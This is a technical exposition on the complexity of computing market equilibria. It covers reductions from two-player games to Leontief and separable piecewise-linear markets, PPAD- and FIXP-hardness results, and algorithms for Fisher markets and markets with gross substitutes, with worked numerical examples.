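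These are the best-response conditions of the game. Dividing y₁, …, yₘ by their sum turns them into probabilities, and the sum for row i is then the row player's expected payoff from that row, up to a factor common to all rows. No row has a sum above 1, and every row with xᵢ > 0 has a sum of exactly 1, so the row player uses only best responses. The division is possible because some good has a positive price and sells out, which gives a trader in the other group positive utility. That trader's own good then also sells out, so both groups contain a trader with positive utility.

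### Recovering the prices

In the opposite direction, we start from an equilibrium of the game in which the row player's expected payoff is u and the column player's is v. Dividing the column player's probabilities by u and the row player's by v gives utility levels y and x that satisfy the complementarity conditions. We still need prices that satisfy the budget equations and are positive exactly for the actions in use.

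With the unused actions left out for now, every remaining good sells out, and the trader for column k buys a share aᵢₖyₖ of row good i. These shares define a random walk in which a token jumps from a trader to one of the buyers of that trader's good, with probabilities equal to the shares they buy. The budget equations, which require each trader's spending to equal their income, hold exactly when the prices are a stationary distribution of this walk, meaning one that a jump leaves unchanged.

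A stationary distribution always exists. All payoffs are positive, so every remaining trader buys from every remaining trader in the other group. The token can therefore get from any of these traders to any other, which makes the stationary distribution unique and gives every trader a positive probability. Codenotti and colleagues prove this by considering two jumps at a time, which take the token from any trader to each member of the same group with positive probability.

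The goods of unused actions get a price of 0. Their owners have no income, and the goods they want are not all free, so they buy nothing. Their goods satisfy the clearing conditions because no action earns more than a best response. The result is a market equilibrium. Its prices solve a system of linear equations, so they are rational if the payoffs and probabilities are.

### A worked example

In this game, the row player's payoff comes first:

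| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 3, 1 | 1, 2 |
| **Bottom** | 1, 3 | 2, 1 |

The only equilibrium is mixed. The row player plays Top with probability 2/3, the column player plays Left with probability 1/3, and each has an expected payoff of 5/3. Dividing the probabilities by 5/3 gives utility levels of 0.4 for Top, 0.2 for Bottom, 0.2 for Left and 0.4 for Right. The budget equations then give prices in the ratio 18 : 11 : 13 : 16.

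| Trader | Needs per unit of utility | Income | Cost per unit of utility | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1 Left, 2 Right | 18 | 13 + 32 = 45 | 0.4 |
| Bottom | 3 Left, 1 Right | 11 | 39 + 16 = 55 | 0.2 |
| Left | 3 Top, 1 Bottom | 13 | 54 + 11 = 65 | 0.2 |
| Right | 1 Top, 2 Bottom | 16 | 18 + 22 = 40 | 0.4 |

All four goods sell out. For instance, the trader for Left buys 0.6 units of the good Top, and the trader for Right buys the other 0.4. Rescaling 0.4 and 0.2 to sum to 1 gives the row player's mixed strategy in the game, (2/3, 1/3), and rescaling 0.2 and 0.4 gives the column player's, (1/3, 2/3).

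The stag hunt has three Nash equilibria, which correspond to three isolated equilibria of the market. Adding 1 to the game's payoffs gives a market with two stag goods and two hare goods. If both players hunt the stag, the stag goods have equal positive prices and the hare goods are free. If both hunt the hare, the reverse holds. In the mixed equilibrium, each stag good costs 2 and each hare good costs 7.

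Hardness results about the set of equilibria also carry over to Leontief markets. Itzhak Gilboa and Eitan Zemel showed in 1989 that it is NP-hard to decide whether a two-player game has more than one equilibrium, or one that uses every action in a given set. It is therefore NP-hard to decide whether a Leontief market has more than one equilibrium, or one in which certain goods have positive prices.

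Codenotti and colleagues use the second problem to show that deciding whether a Leontief market has any equilibrium is also NP-hard. For each good j that should have a positive price, they add a trader who wants only good j and owns one unit of a new good that nobody wants. The new good is worthless, so this trader has no money. If good j were free, the trader would demand an unlimited amount of it, so good j must have a positive price in any equilibrium.

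### What the proof used

Because traders consume goods in fixed proportions, the demand for each good is a linear function of their utility levels, just as a player's expected payoffs are linear in the opponent's probabilities. If traders could substitute one good for another, the proportions would change with the prices and the clearing conditions would no longer be linear.

Each trader i owns only good i and is its sole owner, so trader i has money exactly when good i sells at a positive price. This links whether good i sells out to whether trader i has positive utility, just as a best-response condition links an action's payoff to its probability.

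Dividing the traders into two groups splits the unknowns into two strategies. If all traders wanted all goods, the same argument would produce a single strategy that is a best response to itself, which is a symmetric equilibrium of a symmetric game. The two-group market's requirements, written as one table, are the payoffs of the symmetric game that the small reduction in Goldberg's survey builds from an arbitrary game.

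Recovering the prices also required every trader to want every good of the other group. Without such a condition, a market may lack an equilibrium even though the complementarity conditions have a solution, as in a three-trader example from Codenotti and colleagues. Trader 1 wants only good 1, trader 2 wants goods 1 and 2 in equal amounts, and trader 3 wants two units of good 2 for each unit of good 3. Trader 1 keeps all of good 1, so trader 2 can buy nothing, and good 2 must be free. If good 3 has a positive price, trader 3 can afford to keep the whole unit and wants two units of good 2, but only one exists. If good 3 is free, trader 3's demand is unlimited.

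### Hardness of approximate equilibria

Nash's theorem guarantees that the two-group market has an equilibrium, so the PPAD-hardness of finding a Nash equilibrium in a two-player game carries over to finding an equilibrium in this market. This was the first PPAD-hardness result for markets.

Huang and Teng, in *On the Approximation and Smoothed Complexity of Leontief Market Equilibria*, extended the result to approximate equilibria. Their definition allows both the optimality of bundles and market clearing to be off by a fraction ε. They use the same reduction, with n actions per player and payoffs between 1 and 2.

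The main step limits the probability of bad actions. With prices scaled to add up to 1, the traders together spend at least 1 − ε. No good sells more than 1 + ε units. If a good of price p sells at least √ε less than this limit, total spending is at most 1 + ε − p√ε, so p√ε ≤ 2ε and p ≤ 2√ε. The goods of each group make up about half of the total value, so a unit of utility costs at least about 1/2, and the owner of such a good has a utility of at most about 4√ε. All such owners in one group together have at most about 4n√ε, while the group's total utility is at least about 1/2. With n = 10 and ε = 10⁻⁸, the row player puts less than 1% of the probability on rows that fall short by √ε or more.

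An ε-approximate market equilibrium gives an equilibrium of the game with error of order n√ε, so an error of δ in the game corresponds to a market error of order (δ/n)². If δ is inverse-polynomial in n, so is (δ/n)². Finding an equilibrium of a Leontief market with inverse-polynomial error is therefore PPAD-hard, and there is no FPTAS unless PPAD is contained in P.

Huang and Teng also considered random noise in the data. Spielman and Teng had shown that the simplex method of linear programming, which is slow on some specially constructed inputs, becomes fast once a little noise is added to the numbers. If an algorithm for Leontief markets were similarly fast on noisy inputs, one could quickly solve any game by building its market, adding noise and translating the equilibrium back. Noise of size σ adds an error of order n^1.5·√σ, so a polynomially small σ keeps the error small enough. Therefore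 no algorithm for Leontief markets runs in expected time polynomial in n and 1/σ on noisy inputs unless PPAD is contained in RP, the class of problems that randomised algorithms can solve in polynomial time.

These results do not cover constant errors, for which Huang and Teng conjectured that a PTAS exists. Codenotti and colleagues had already adapted the small-support algorithm for games to Leontief markets in which each of the ℓ traders owns one good, wants all goods, and has a largest requirement at most κ times the smallest. The adapted algorithm takes time ℓ^(O(κ² log ℓ/ε²)), which is quasi-polynomial for constant κ and ε.

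Because the hardness result tolerates error, it extends to CES utilities with a low elasticity of substitution s, as Chen and colleagues point out in their paper on SPLC markets. With suitable weights, a CES trader buys each good j in proportion to dⱼ/pⱼˢ, where dⱼ is the Leontief requirement. If s = 0.01, a tenfold price difference between two goods changes the proportions by only about 2%, since 10^0.01 ≈ 1.023. An equilibrium of the CES market is then nearly an equilibrium of the Leontief market, so finding one is PPAD-hard if s is small enough. The error must shrink as the market grows, so this argument also requires s to shrink, and proving hardness for a fixed elasticity takes a different construction.

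### Exact equilibria and FIXP

The markets built from games have rational equilibria. *A Note on Exchange Market Equilibria with Leontief's Utility* (Ye, 2005) shows more generally that if a Leontief market has an equilibrium and no good has two owners, then it has a rational equilibrium. We can replace a trader who owns several goods with several traders who own one good each and want goods in the same proportions. Their combined demand is the same as the original trader's, so the market reduces to one with a single good per trader. Once we know which goods have positive prices, the utility levels solve one linear system and the prices solve another.

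Exact equilibria become much harder to find when several traders may own the same good. Garg, Mehta and colleagues proved that the problem is then FIXP-hard (*Leontief Exchange Markets Can Solve Multivariate Polynomial Equations*, 2014). They start from a three-player game and write its equilibrium conditions as polynomial equations. For each action, the expected payoff plus a slack variable equals the player's best payoff, and the slack times the action's probability equals zero. They break these equations into equalities, sums with non-negative coefficients, and products of two variables, and represent each variable by the price of a good. A trader who owns and wants only a reference good keeps its price positive, and the other prices are measured relative to it.

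To force two prices pₐ and p_b to be equal, they use two traders and an additional good r that nobody else owns or wants:

- Trader 1 owns one unit each of b and r, and wants a and r in equal amounts.
- Trader 2 owns one unit each of a and r, and wants b and r in equal amounts.

Trader 1's utility is α = (p_b + p_r)/(pₐ + p_r), and trader 2's is 1/α. Together they want α + 1/α units of r, but only two units exist. Since α + 1/α is greater than 2 unless α = 1, the prices of a and b must be equal at equilibrium. If a and r cost 1 and b costs 2, for example, the traders want 3/2 + 2/3 units of r, which is more than 2. At equilibrium the two traders want exactly what they together own, so the gadget does not change the supply of a and b elsewhere. Garg and colleagues call such a group a closed submarket. A similar pair of traders enforces sums of prices.

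A different gadget enforces products of prices. Suppose the reference good costs 1, one trader owns a unit of good a and wants only good c, and the rest of the gadget leaves exactly p_b units of good c for this trader. The trader must spend its income of pₐ to buy all of these units, which cost p_b·p_c, so pₐ = p_b·p_c.

One component turns a unit of a good with price p into p/q units of a good with price q, which is difficult because the prices aren't known in advance. Its first trader owns H units of the second good, where H is a large constant, and wants equal amounts of the first good and an auxiliary good. Gadgets that compute sums set the auxiliary good's price to Hq − p, and the owner of its single unit wants only the second good. With H = 10, q = 2 and p = 3, the auxiliary good costs 17, so its owner buys 8.5 of the ten units of the second good, leaving p/q = 1.5.

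The market always has an equilibrium because the game does. Yannakakis had shown that finding an exact equilibrium of a Leontief exchange market is also in FIXP, so the problem is FIXP-complete. Deciding whether an arbitrary Leontief market has an equilibrium is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. This strengthens the NP-hardness result of Codenotti and colleagues.

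### Why Leontief Fisher markets are easy

In a Fisher market with the same utilities, an algorithm can find prices to any accuracy ε in time polynomial in the size of the market and log(1/ε). Let eᵢ be buyer i's money, uᵢ the buyer's utility and dᵢⱼ the amount of good j the buyer needs per unit of utility, with one unit of each good for sale. Edmund Eisenberg and David Gale's convex program, in the form that Ye uses for Leontief utilities, is:

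maximise e₁ log u₁ + e₂ log u₂ + … subject to d₁ⱼu₁ + d₂ⱼu₂ + … ≤ 1 for every good j.

The prices are the program's Lagrange multipliers, which measure how quickly the maximum would rise if the supply of each good increased. At the optimum, eᵢ/uᵢ equals the cost of a unit of utility, the sum of dᵢⱼpⱼ over all goods, so each buyer spends all their money. Any good that does not sell out has a price of zero. The optimum therefore satisfies the same clearing conditions as an exchange market. The utility levels are unique because the logarithm is strictly concave, so the market cannot have separate equilibria like those of the stag hunt market.

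The only difference from the exchange market is the budget. In the exchange market, trader i's income is pᵢ, which the program requires as an input before it can compute the prices. Ye describes the exchange problem as a search for weights that the program returns as prices. Finding such weights is a fixed-point problem, even though computing prices from given weights is easy.

The worked example shows that repeating the computation may not help. If the four traders have fixed budgets of 14.5 each, the program sets the prices of Left and Right at 21.75 and 7.25, and gives Top and Bottom the same two prices. Using these prices as the new budgets changes the prices of Left and Right to 3.625 and 25.375. The equilibrium prices on this scale are 13 and 16, so the second step overshoots and ends further away than the first.

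The same program solves exchange markets with proportional endowments, where incomes do not depend on relative prices. The two-group market is the opposite extreme, because each trader's income depends on a single price.

Rational solutions do not make the problem easier. Ye gives an example with three traders and three goods whose Fisher version has an irrational price, while its exchange version has at least five rational equilibria. Yet the Fisher problem is the one that a fast algorithm can solve to any accuracy. According to *Spending is not Easier than Trading* (Chen and Teng, 2009), results like these led to a common belief that equilibria are easier to compute in Fisher markets than in exchange markets.

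## Markets with separable piecewise-linear utilities

A hardness proof for SPLC utilities needs a different way to represent a game from the Leontief encoding, because the utility a trader gets from one good does not depend on how much of the others the trader has. The trader's utility level therefore does not determine the bundle, and the clearing conditions no longer look like best-response conditions.

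Results for linear utilities suggested that SPLC markets might also be easy to solve. Nenakov and Primak published a polynomial-time algorithm for linear exchange markets in 1983, and several others followed, including the one in *A Combinatorial Polynomial Algorithm for the Linear Arrow-Debreu Market* (2012). According to Chen and Teng, the algorithms known in 2009 relied on the set of equilibria being convex. The Leontief market built from the stag hunt has three isolated equilibria, so its equilibrium set is not convex. It was unclear whether SPLC markets were closer to the linear case or the Leontief case, and Vijay Vazirani called finding a polynomial-time algorithm for separable concave utilities "a premier open question".

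A single kink in a utility function can make a buyer with a fixed amount of money want less of one good when another becomes more expensive. Suppose a buyer has 4 units of money and gets a utility of 3 from the first loaf of bread, nothing from further loaves, and 1 from each apple. If both goods cost 1, the buyer takes one loaf and three apples. If the price of bread rises to 2, the loaf is still the best value, so the buyer takes it and can afford only two apples. With linear utilities and the same money, more expensive bread could only move spending towards apples. In their 2009 paper on SPLC markets, Chen and colleagues used this effect of kinked utilities to encode two-player games.

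### Keeping prices within a factor of two

The reduction represents each probability by the price of a good, so it must first confine the prices to a fixed range. Chen and colleagues do this with a linear market that they call price-regulating. For n goods, the market has one trader for every ordered pair (i, j) of different goods. The trader for (i, j) owns 1/n unit of good i and gets utility 2 per unit of good i and 1 per unit of good j.

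With two goods, there are two traders, who each own half a unit of a different good. Each trader gets utility 2 per unit of their own good and 1 per unit of the other. If good 1 costs 1 and good 2 costs 1.5, the owner of good 2 gets 2/1.5 ≈ 1.33 utility per unit of money from good 2 and 1 from good 1, and so keeps good 2. The owner of good 1 also keeps good 1, and the market clears without any trade. The same happens whenever neither price is more than twice the other. If good 2 costs 2.5, its owner gets only 0.8 per unit of money from it, sells all of it and wants 1.25 units of good 1. Nobody buys good 2, so the market does not clear.

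The argument for n goods is similar. If prices are scaled so that the lowest is 1 and all of them lie between 1 and 2, every trader is content to keep their own good. Suppose instead that good 1, the most expensive, costs more than twice as much as good 2, the cheapest. Trader (1, 2) then sells all their 1/n unit of good 1 and buys good 2. The other owners of good 1 can afford at most the amount of it they already own, and everyone else prefers their own good. At least 1/n unit of good 1 therefore remains unsold, out of a supply of (n − 1)/n units. This is a fraction of at least 1/(n − 1), which exceeds the allowed clearing error of 1/n.

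Adding a trader with a much smaller endowment is enough to push a price to one end of its range. Suppose a newcomer to the two-good market brings 0.01 units of good 1 and wants only good 2. The owner of good 2 has to trade some of it for good 1, and is willing to do so only if good 2 costs exactly twice as much. The prices are therefore 1 and 2, and the newcomer gets 0.005 units of good 2. If the newcomer instead brings good 2 and wants good 1, the prices are 2 and 1.

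In general, the price of a good depends on what the small traders do with it as a group:

| Small traders' purchases of the good | Price of the good |
|---|---|
| Less than they brought | 1 |
| More than they brought | 2 |
| Exactly what they brought | Anything from 1 to 2 |

If the small traders buy less of a good than they brought, the regulating traders must take the surplus. Those who own the good can afford no more of it than they already had, so one who owns another good must buy it, which happens only if that other good costs twice as much. If the small traders buy more than they brought, a regulating trader who owns the good must sell some, which happens only if it costs twice as much as another good. The price minus 1 therefore behaves like the output of the comparison gadget in a graphical game, including its arbitrary value on ties.

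### Traders who compare payoffs

The reduction starts from the 10-sparse two-player games that Chen, Deng and Teng proved hard, with n actions per player and payoffs between −1 and 1. Its market has 2n + 2 goods: one for each row, one for each column, a reference good and a spare good. A price-regulating market for these goods keeps all prices between 1 and 2. Each action's weight is the price of its good minus 1, and scaling a player's weights to sum to 1 gives a mixed strategy.

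For every ordered pair of rows (i, j), a comparing trader tests whether row i earns as much as row j against the column weights. The trader owns 1/n⁴ unit of row i's good. For each column, the difference between the two rows' payoffs, divided by n⁵, gives an amount of the column's good that the trader also owns if row i pays more, or wants to buy if row j pays more. If the total amounts owned and wanted differ, an amount of the reference good makes them equal.

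The trader's utility has three levels:

1. The wanted column goods and reference good give 27 per unit, up to the stated amounts.
2. The good of row i gives 9 per unit, up to 1/n⁴ unit.
3. The spare good gives 3 per unit without limit.

Further amounts of the goods in the first two levels give 1 per unit. Utilities at successive levels differ by a factor of 3, while prices differ by at most a factor of 2. The order in which the trader buys therefore doesn't depend on the prices.

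For example, let n = 10 and measure goods in parcels of 10⁻⁵ units. Suppose row i has payoff 1 against Left and 0 against Right, row j has payoff 0 against Left and 0.5 against Right, and the two rows have equal payoffs against every other column. The trader owns ten parcels of row i's good and one of Left's good. It wants half a parcel of Right's good and, to make the totals equal, half a parcel of the reference good, which always costs 1.

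If Left's good costs 1.2 and Right's costs 1.8, the weights are 0.2 and 0.8, so row i earns 0.2 and row j earns 0.4. The trader receives 1.2 for the parcel of Left's good and pays 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.4 for the goods at the first level. The shortfall of 0.2 equals the difference between the two payoffs. The trader covers it with money that would otherwise buy back row i's good, and so buys back slightly less than the ten parcels sold. The resulting surplus pushes the good's price towards 1 and row i's weight towards 0. If the prices of Left's and Right's goods are exchanged, row i earns 0.8 and row j earns 0.1. The trader then has 1.8 − 1.1 = 0.7 left over, buys back all ten parcels and spends the rest on the spare good.

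The calculation works for any prices because the trader sells and buys the same total number of units in this exchange. Each price is 1 plus a weight, and the 1s cancel. With p as the price of row i's good, the money left for that good is

p/n⁴ + (payoff of row i − payoff of row j)/n⁵.

The comparing traders for (i, j) and (j, i) each own exactly the column goods and reference good that the other wants, so their purchases balance. Similar traders compare the columns.

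The market described so far has an equilibrium in which every price is 1. All weights are then zero, so no action earns more than another and no mixed strategy can be recovered from the prices. Chen and colleagues therefore add 2n traders, one for each row and one for each column. Each owns 1/n¹² unit of the reference good and wants only the good for their row or column.

These traders bring some of the reference good and buy none of it, which keeps its price at 1. They also create a little extra demand for every row's and column's good. If a row earns at least as much as every other row, no comparing trader leaves a surplus of that row's good, so the extra demand raises the good's price to 2 and the row's weight to 1. Each player's weights therefore sum to at least 1.

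### Tracking the error

The proof has to work when the market clears only approximately. Chen and colleagues allow a clearing error of n⁻¹³ and show that the mixed strategies form an n⁻⁶-well-supported equilibrium of the game. They choose the endowments so that each effect on a row's good outweighs the next smaller one:

| Effect on the good of a row | Size | Size for n = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Surplus if the row earns n⁻⁶ less than another | at least 1/(2n¹¹) | 5 × 10⁻¹² |
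| Extra demand from the row's very small trader | 1/(2n¹²) to 1/n¹² | 0.5 to 1 × 10⁻¹² |
| Clearing error | at most 3/n¹³ | 0.3 × 10⁻¹² |

A payoff gap of n⁻⁶ costs the comparing trader n⁻⁶/n⁵ = n⁻¹¹ in money. Since the good's price is at most 2, this gives the surplus in the first line. The surplus exceeds the sum of the extra demand and the clearing error, so the price is exactly 1 and the row has weight 0. For a best row, there is no surplus, and the extra demand exceeds the clearing error, so the price is exactly 2.

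Scaling the weights into probabilities adds no further error, because dividing by a sum of at least 1 never widens a payoff gap. If a gap exceeds n⁻⁶ after scaling, it also exceeded n⁻⁶ before, so the worse row has probability 0.

The other sizes keep the prices in their range. About 2n² comparing traders own roughly 1/n⁴ unit each, so their combined endowment is of order 1/n². The regulating traders would leave 1/n unit of an overpriced good unsold, which is more than the comparing traders could buy even if they spent all their money on it.

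Because the game is sparse, two rows differ in at most 20 columns, so the goods at the first level cost on the order of 1/n⁵, and the trader can always afford them by selling row i's good. Sparsity also limits the number of goods each trader wants.

### What the theorem covers

Chen and colleagues prove that finding an equilibrium with clearing error n⁻¹³, where n is now the number of goods, is PPAD-hard even for markets with these restrictions:

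- Each trader's utility from each good has at most two linear pieces.
- Every utility function that is not zero throughout has slopes between 1 and 27.
- Each trader owns at most 23 goods and wants at most 23.
- The economy graph is strongly connected, so an equilibrium exists.

The theorem rules out an FPTAS unless PPAD is contained in P, but it does not rule out a PTAS. Vazirani and Yannakakis proved that the problem is in PPAD, so the theorem makes it PPAD-complete.

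Chen and colleagues remark that their construction also works if bundles may be slightly worse than optimal, and that any constant above 1 can replace 27. The number 23 counts up to 20 column goods, the row's own good, the reference good and the spare good. The limit of 20 comes from the ten non-zero entries allowed in each row and column of the game. The 3-sparse win-lose games of Batziou and colleagues would reduce 23 to at most six, because one row can pay more than another in at most three columns. The permitted error would be smaller, as it is in those games.

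Hardness requires at least two pieces, because with one piece the utilities are linear and a polynomial-time algorithm exists. It also requires both the number of goods and the number of traders to be unbounded, because Devanur and Kannan found a polynomial-time algorithm for SPLC markets in which either number is constant.

### Hardness with fixed incomes

In the exchange market, a comparing trader's income depends on prices because the trader sells column goods. A Fisher market fixes incomes, and this alone makes equilibria easy to compute when utilities are Leontief.

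The convex program that solves Leontief Fisher markets fails for SPLC utilities, as Vazirani and Yannakakis point out. Suppose a single buyer has 3 units of money, and the market has two units of one good. The buyer gets a utility of 4 from the first unit and 1 from the second. The program maximises 3 log u, which gives u = 5. An extra unit of supply would add 1 to the utility, so the program sets the price at 3 × 1/5 = 0.6. The two units then cost 1.2, and the buyer has 1.8 left over. The true equilibrium price is 1.5. For Leontief and linear utilities, doubling a bundle doubles its utility, so buyers spend all their money at the program's prices.

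Vazirani and Yannakakis and, independently, Chen and Teng proved in 2009 that finding an equilibrium of an SPLC Fisher market is PPAD-hard. As in the bread example, both proofs use the fact that when a buyer first purchases fixed amounts of some goods, the money left for other goods depends on the prices of the first ones.

Vazirani and Yannakakis convert the exchange market of Chen and colleagues into a Fisher market with the same equilibrium prices. One large buyer with 2 + 1/n units of money replaces all the regulating traders. This buyer gets a utility of 2 per unit from the first 2 + 1/n units of each good and 1 per unit after that. If one good cost more than twice as much as another, the buyer would buy none of the more expensive one, and almost all of it would go unsold. The supply of each good equals the total amount of money, so the prices sum to 1.

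Each remaining trader becomes a buyer whose fixed budget is the largest amount of any good that the trader owned. For example, suppose three goods have prices 0.25, 0.35 and 0.40, and a trader owns 0.01 units of the first good and nothing else. The corresponding buyer has 0.01 units of money and a strong preference for the first 0.01 units of each of the other two goods. These cost 0.0035 + 0.0040 = 0.0075, leaving 0.0025, which is what the trader would have earned by selling 0.01 units of the first good at 0.25.

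In general, let e be the largest of the trader's endowments w₁, w₂, …. The buyer first purchases e − wⱼ units of each good j. Since the prices sum to 1, these purchases cost e minus the value of the trader's endowment, which leaves the buyer with exactly the trader's income in the exchange market. After that, the buyer's utility function copies the trader's. The initial purchases give three times as much utility per unit as the steepest piece of the copied function, and prices differ by at most a factor of 2, so the buyer always makes them first. The conversion keeps the clearing error at order n⁻¹³, but each of these buyers wants almost every good, and a utility function can have three pieces.

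Chen and Teng keep the market sparse by representing each weight with a pair of goods. One regulating buyer with 3 units of money wants only the two goods in the pair, and there is about one unit of each for sale. The buyer gets a utility of 2 per unit from the partner good. The row's or column's own good, here called the main good, gives 4 per unit up to one unit and 1 per unit after that. The buyer behaves as follows:

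| Price of partner good | Price of main good | Purchases |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 1.6 | 1 unit of each |
| 0.8 | 2.2 | 3.75 units of the partner good |
| 2.2 | 0.8 | 3.75 units of the main good |

In the first line, the main good gives 4/1.6 = 2.5 utility per unit of money for the first unit and only 0.625 after that, while the partner good gives 2/1.4 ≈ 1.43. So the buyer spends 1.6 on one unit of the main good and the remaining 1.4 on one unit of the partner good. In the other two lines, one good goes unsold. The two prices must therefore add up to 3, and neither can be more than twice the other, so the main good's price can be anything from 1 to 2. The weight is again this price minus 1. With linear utilities, the price could not vary like this, because the equilibrium prices of a linear Fisher market are unique.

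Comparing buyers can now measure payoffs without owning anything. For each column in which the payoffs of rows i and j differ, let c be row i's payoff minus row j's. The buyer for these rows first purchases 2 parcels of the partner good and 2 + c parcels of the main good in that column's pair, where a parcel is 1/n¹³ unit. The 2 keeps the amounts from becoming negative, since c can be as low as −2. The two prices add up to 3, so these purchases cost 6 + c + cw, where w is the column's weight. The buyer's budget includes 6 + c for every such column, so the total overspend is the payoff of row i minus that of row j.

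For the rows in the earlier example, c is 1 for Left and −0.5 for Right. With weights 0.8 and 0.2, Left's purchases cost 2 × 1.2 + 3 × 1.8 = 7.8 and Right's cost 2 × 1.8 + 1.5 × 1.2 = 5.4. The total is 13.2, but the budget provides only 12.5 for these purchases. The overspend of 0.7 equals the difference between the rows' payoffs of 0.8 and 0.1.

The buyer then spends the rest of the money on the partner and main goods of row j and can no longer afford the full amount of the main good. The resulting surplus pushes the main good's price down to 1, so row j has weight 0. Instead of using the very small traders of the exchange market, Chen and Teng have each regulating buyer value the first 1 + 1/n²⁰ units of the main good at the higher rate, rather than only the first unit. This creates the slight extra demand that gives a best row a weight of about 1.

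Computing an approximate equilibrium of a Fisher market is PPAD-hard even when each buyer wants at most 43 goods and the utility function for each of those goods has at most two linear pieces, with slopes between 1 and 81. The hardness holds for a clearing error of n⁻²¹, so there is again no FPTAS unless PPAD is contained in P.

With the usual translation from Fisher to exchange markets, the result also shows that SPLC exchange markets remain hard under Arrow and Debreu's original existence conditions. The regulating traders of Chen and colleagues do not meet those conditions because each owns only one good.

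### An algorithm that is fast on random markets

Garg, Mehta and colleagues (2015), in *A Complementary Pivot Algorithm for Market Equilibrium under Separable, Piecewise-Linear Concave Utilities*, gave an algorithm that finds exact equilibria of SPLC exchange markets and seems fast in practice. It extends Curtis Eaves's 1976 algorithm for linear markets. Eaves had concluded that his approach could not handle piecewise-linear concave utilities in general, because Andreu Mas-Colell had shown him a Leontief market with only irrational equilibria. SPLC markets do have rational equilibria, but this was not proved until 2009.

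The algorithm keeps every price at 1 or above and uses a variable z to measure how far traders underspend. A trader spends their income minus z, or nothing if their income is below z. A good can remain partly unsold only while its price is 1. At the start, all prices are 1 and z equals the largest income, so nobody buys anything. The algorithm then follows a path of straight segments, changing direction when, for instance, a trader finishes a piece of a utility function or a good sells out and its price begins to rise. When z reaches 0, all traders spend their whole income and the market clears. Garg and colleagues prove that if the economy graph is strongly connected, the path cannot go to infinity, so it must end at an equilibrium.

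This proof also shows that an equilibrium exists without using a fixed-point theorem. Apart from degenerate cases, the other paths join the remaining equilibria in pairs, so the number of equilibria is odd. The algorithm gives a more direct proof that the problem is in PPAD, since it follows a path from a known starting point to another end. If the number of goods or traders is constant, the path has polynomially many steps. *On Computability of Equilibria in Markets with Production* (2013) extended the method to markets where firms turn some goods into others, with SPLC production.

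On randomly generated markets, the number of steps grew linearly with the total number of pieces in the utility functions. This cannot hold for all markets unless PPAD is contained in P. Garg and colleagues expect the worst case to be exponential, as it is for the simplex method for linear programming, but they left constructing such markets as an open problem. The markets in the hardness proof are very different from random ones. For a game with ten actions per player, they combine endowments of 0.1 and 10⁻¹², and the outcome depends on the smallest.

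## Which utility functions make a market hard

An equilibrium of an exchange market with linear utilities can be computed in polynomial time, but allowing one kink per utility function makes the problem PPAD-hard. Economists knew by the end of the 1950s that simple price adjustments lead to an equilibrium when goods are gross substitutes. In *The Complexity of Non-Monotone Markets*, Chen, Paparas and Yannakakis (2017) identified a nearly opposite property, non-monotonicity, that makes markets hard.

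### Weak gross substitutes

A trader's demand satisfies weak gross substitutes if raising some prices never lowers demand for the goods whose prices stay the same. In an exchange market, higher prices raise the incomes of the traders who own the goods, so the definition allows the trader's budget to rise too.

Suppose a farmer owns one crate of apples and splits any income equally between apples and bread. A baker owns one crate of bread and spends a quarter of any income on apples and the rest on bread. If a crate of either good costs 1, they together want 0.75 crates of apples and 1.25 crates of bread. If the price of bread rises to q while apples still cost 1, the demand for bread falls to 0.5/q + 0.75, and the demand for apples grows to 0.5 + 0.25q because the baker is richer. At q = 2, demand for each good equals the one crate available.

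The same procedure works in general. It starts from any positive prices and keeps raising the price of each good whose demand exceeds its supply. Prices cannot rise forever, because some equilibrium prices can be scaled up until none is below its starting value, and no price rises past its scaled equilibrium value. Suppose the price of bread has reached that value while no other price has passed its own. Raising the other prices to their equilibrium values would not lower the demand for bread, so the current demand is at most the equilibrium demand, which equals the supply. The price of bread therefore stops rising. Traders spend all their income, so the total value of what they want equals the total value of what exists. Once no good is in excess demand, every good therefore sells out.

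In 1874, Léon Walras described a similar process, called tâtonnement, in which prices can also fall. Arrow, Block and Hurwicz proved in 1959 that a continuous version converges under weak gross substitutes. Herbert Scarf found a Leontief market in which it does not always converge. Codenotti, Pemmaraju and Varadarajan gave the first polynomial-time algorithm for markets with weak gross substitutes.

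Garg, Husić and Végh (2019) showed in *Auction Algorithms for Market Equilibrium with Weak Gross Substitute Demands* that an auction in which prices only rise finds an approximate market equilibrium. Traders outbid one another for goods, and because their demands satisfy weak gross substitutes, they still want what they bought earlier at lower prices. At the end, each trader holds part of a bundle that is optimal at prices within a factor of 1 + ε of the final ones, and the unsold goods make up at most a fraction ε of the total value.

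### Markets with polynomial-time algorithms

**Linear utilities** satisfy weak gross substitutes, and a change of variables also makes their equilibrium conditions convex. Suppose trader i owns the only unit of good i, gets utility uᵢⱼ per unit of good j and ends up with total utility uᵢ. At an equilibrium, no good offers better value than the trader's own bundle, so uᵢ/pᵢ ≥ uᵢⱼ/pⱼ for every j. Taking logarithms, with yⱼ = log pⱼ, gives

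log uᵢ ≥ log uᵢⱼ + yᵢ − yⱼ.

The left side is a concave function of the allocation and the right side is linear in the yⱼ, so the solutions form a convex set. Conversely, any allocation of all the goods that satisfies these conditions is an equilibrium. The conditions form Nenakov and Primak's convex program, which Kamal Jain rediscovered and solved exactly in polynomial time. *A Strongly Polynomial Algorithm for Linear Exchange Markets* (2018) gives a method whose number of arithmetic steps does not depend on the size of the input numbers. It takes on the order of n⁹m·log²n steps for n traders and m pairs of a trader and a good the trader wants.

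**Cobb-Douglas utilities** are the limit of CES utilities as ρ tends to 0. Traders with these utilities spend a fixed share of their income on each good, as the farmer and baker do above. The money spent on each good is a linear function of the prices, so the equilibrium prices solve a system of linear equations. In the example, the price of bread must equal half the price of apples plus three quarters of the price of bread, so bread costs twice as much as apples. *Efficiently Computing Equilibria in Budget-Aggregation Games* (2025) credits Curtis Eaves with the algorithm for these exchange markets.

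**CES utilities with ρ between 0 and 1** satisfy weak gross substitutes. A trader who weights all goods equally spends a share of the budget on each good proportional to p^(1−s), where p is the good's price and s = 1/(1 − ρ) is the elasticity of substitution. Since s is above 1, raising the price of one good reduces its share of the budget and leaves more for the others.

If ρ is negative, s is below 1 and the effect reverses. At ρ = −1, the share of income spent on each good is proportional to the square root of its price. If the price of apples rises from 1 to 4 while bread still costs 1, the share spent on apples rises from 1/2 to 2/3, so a trader with a fixed income buys a third less bread.

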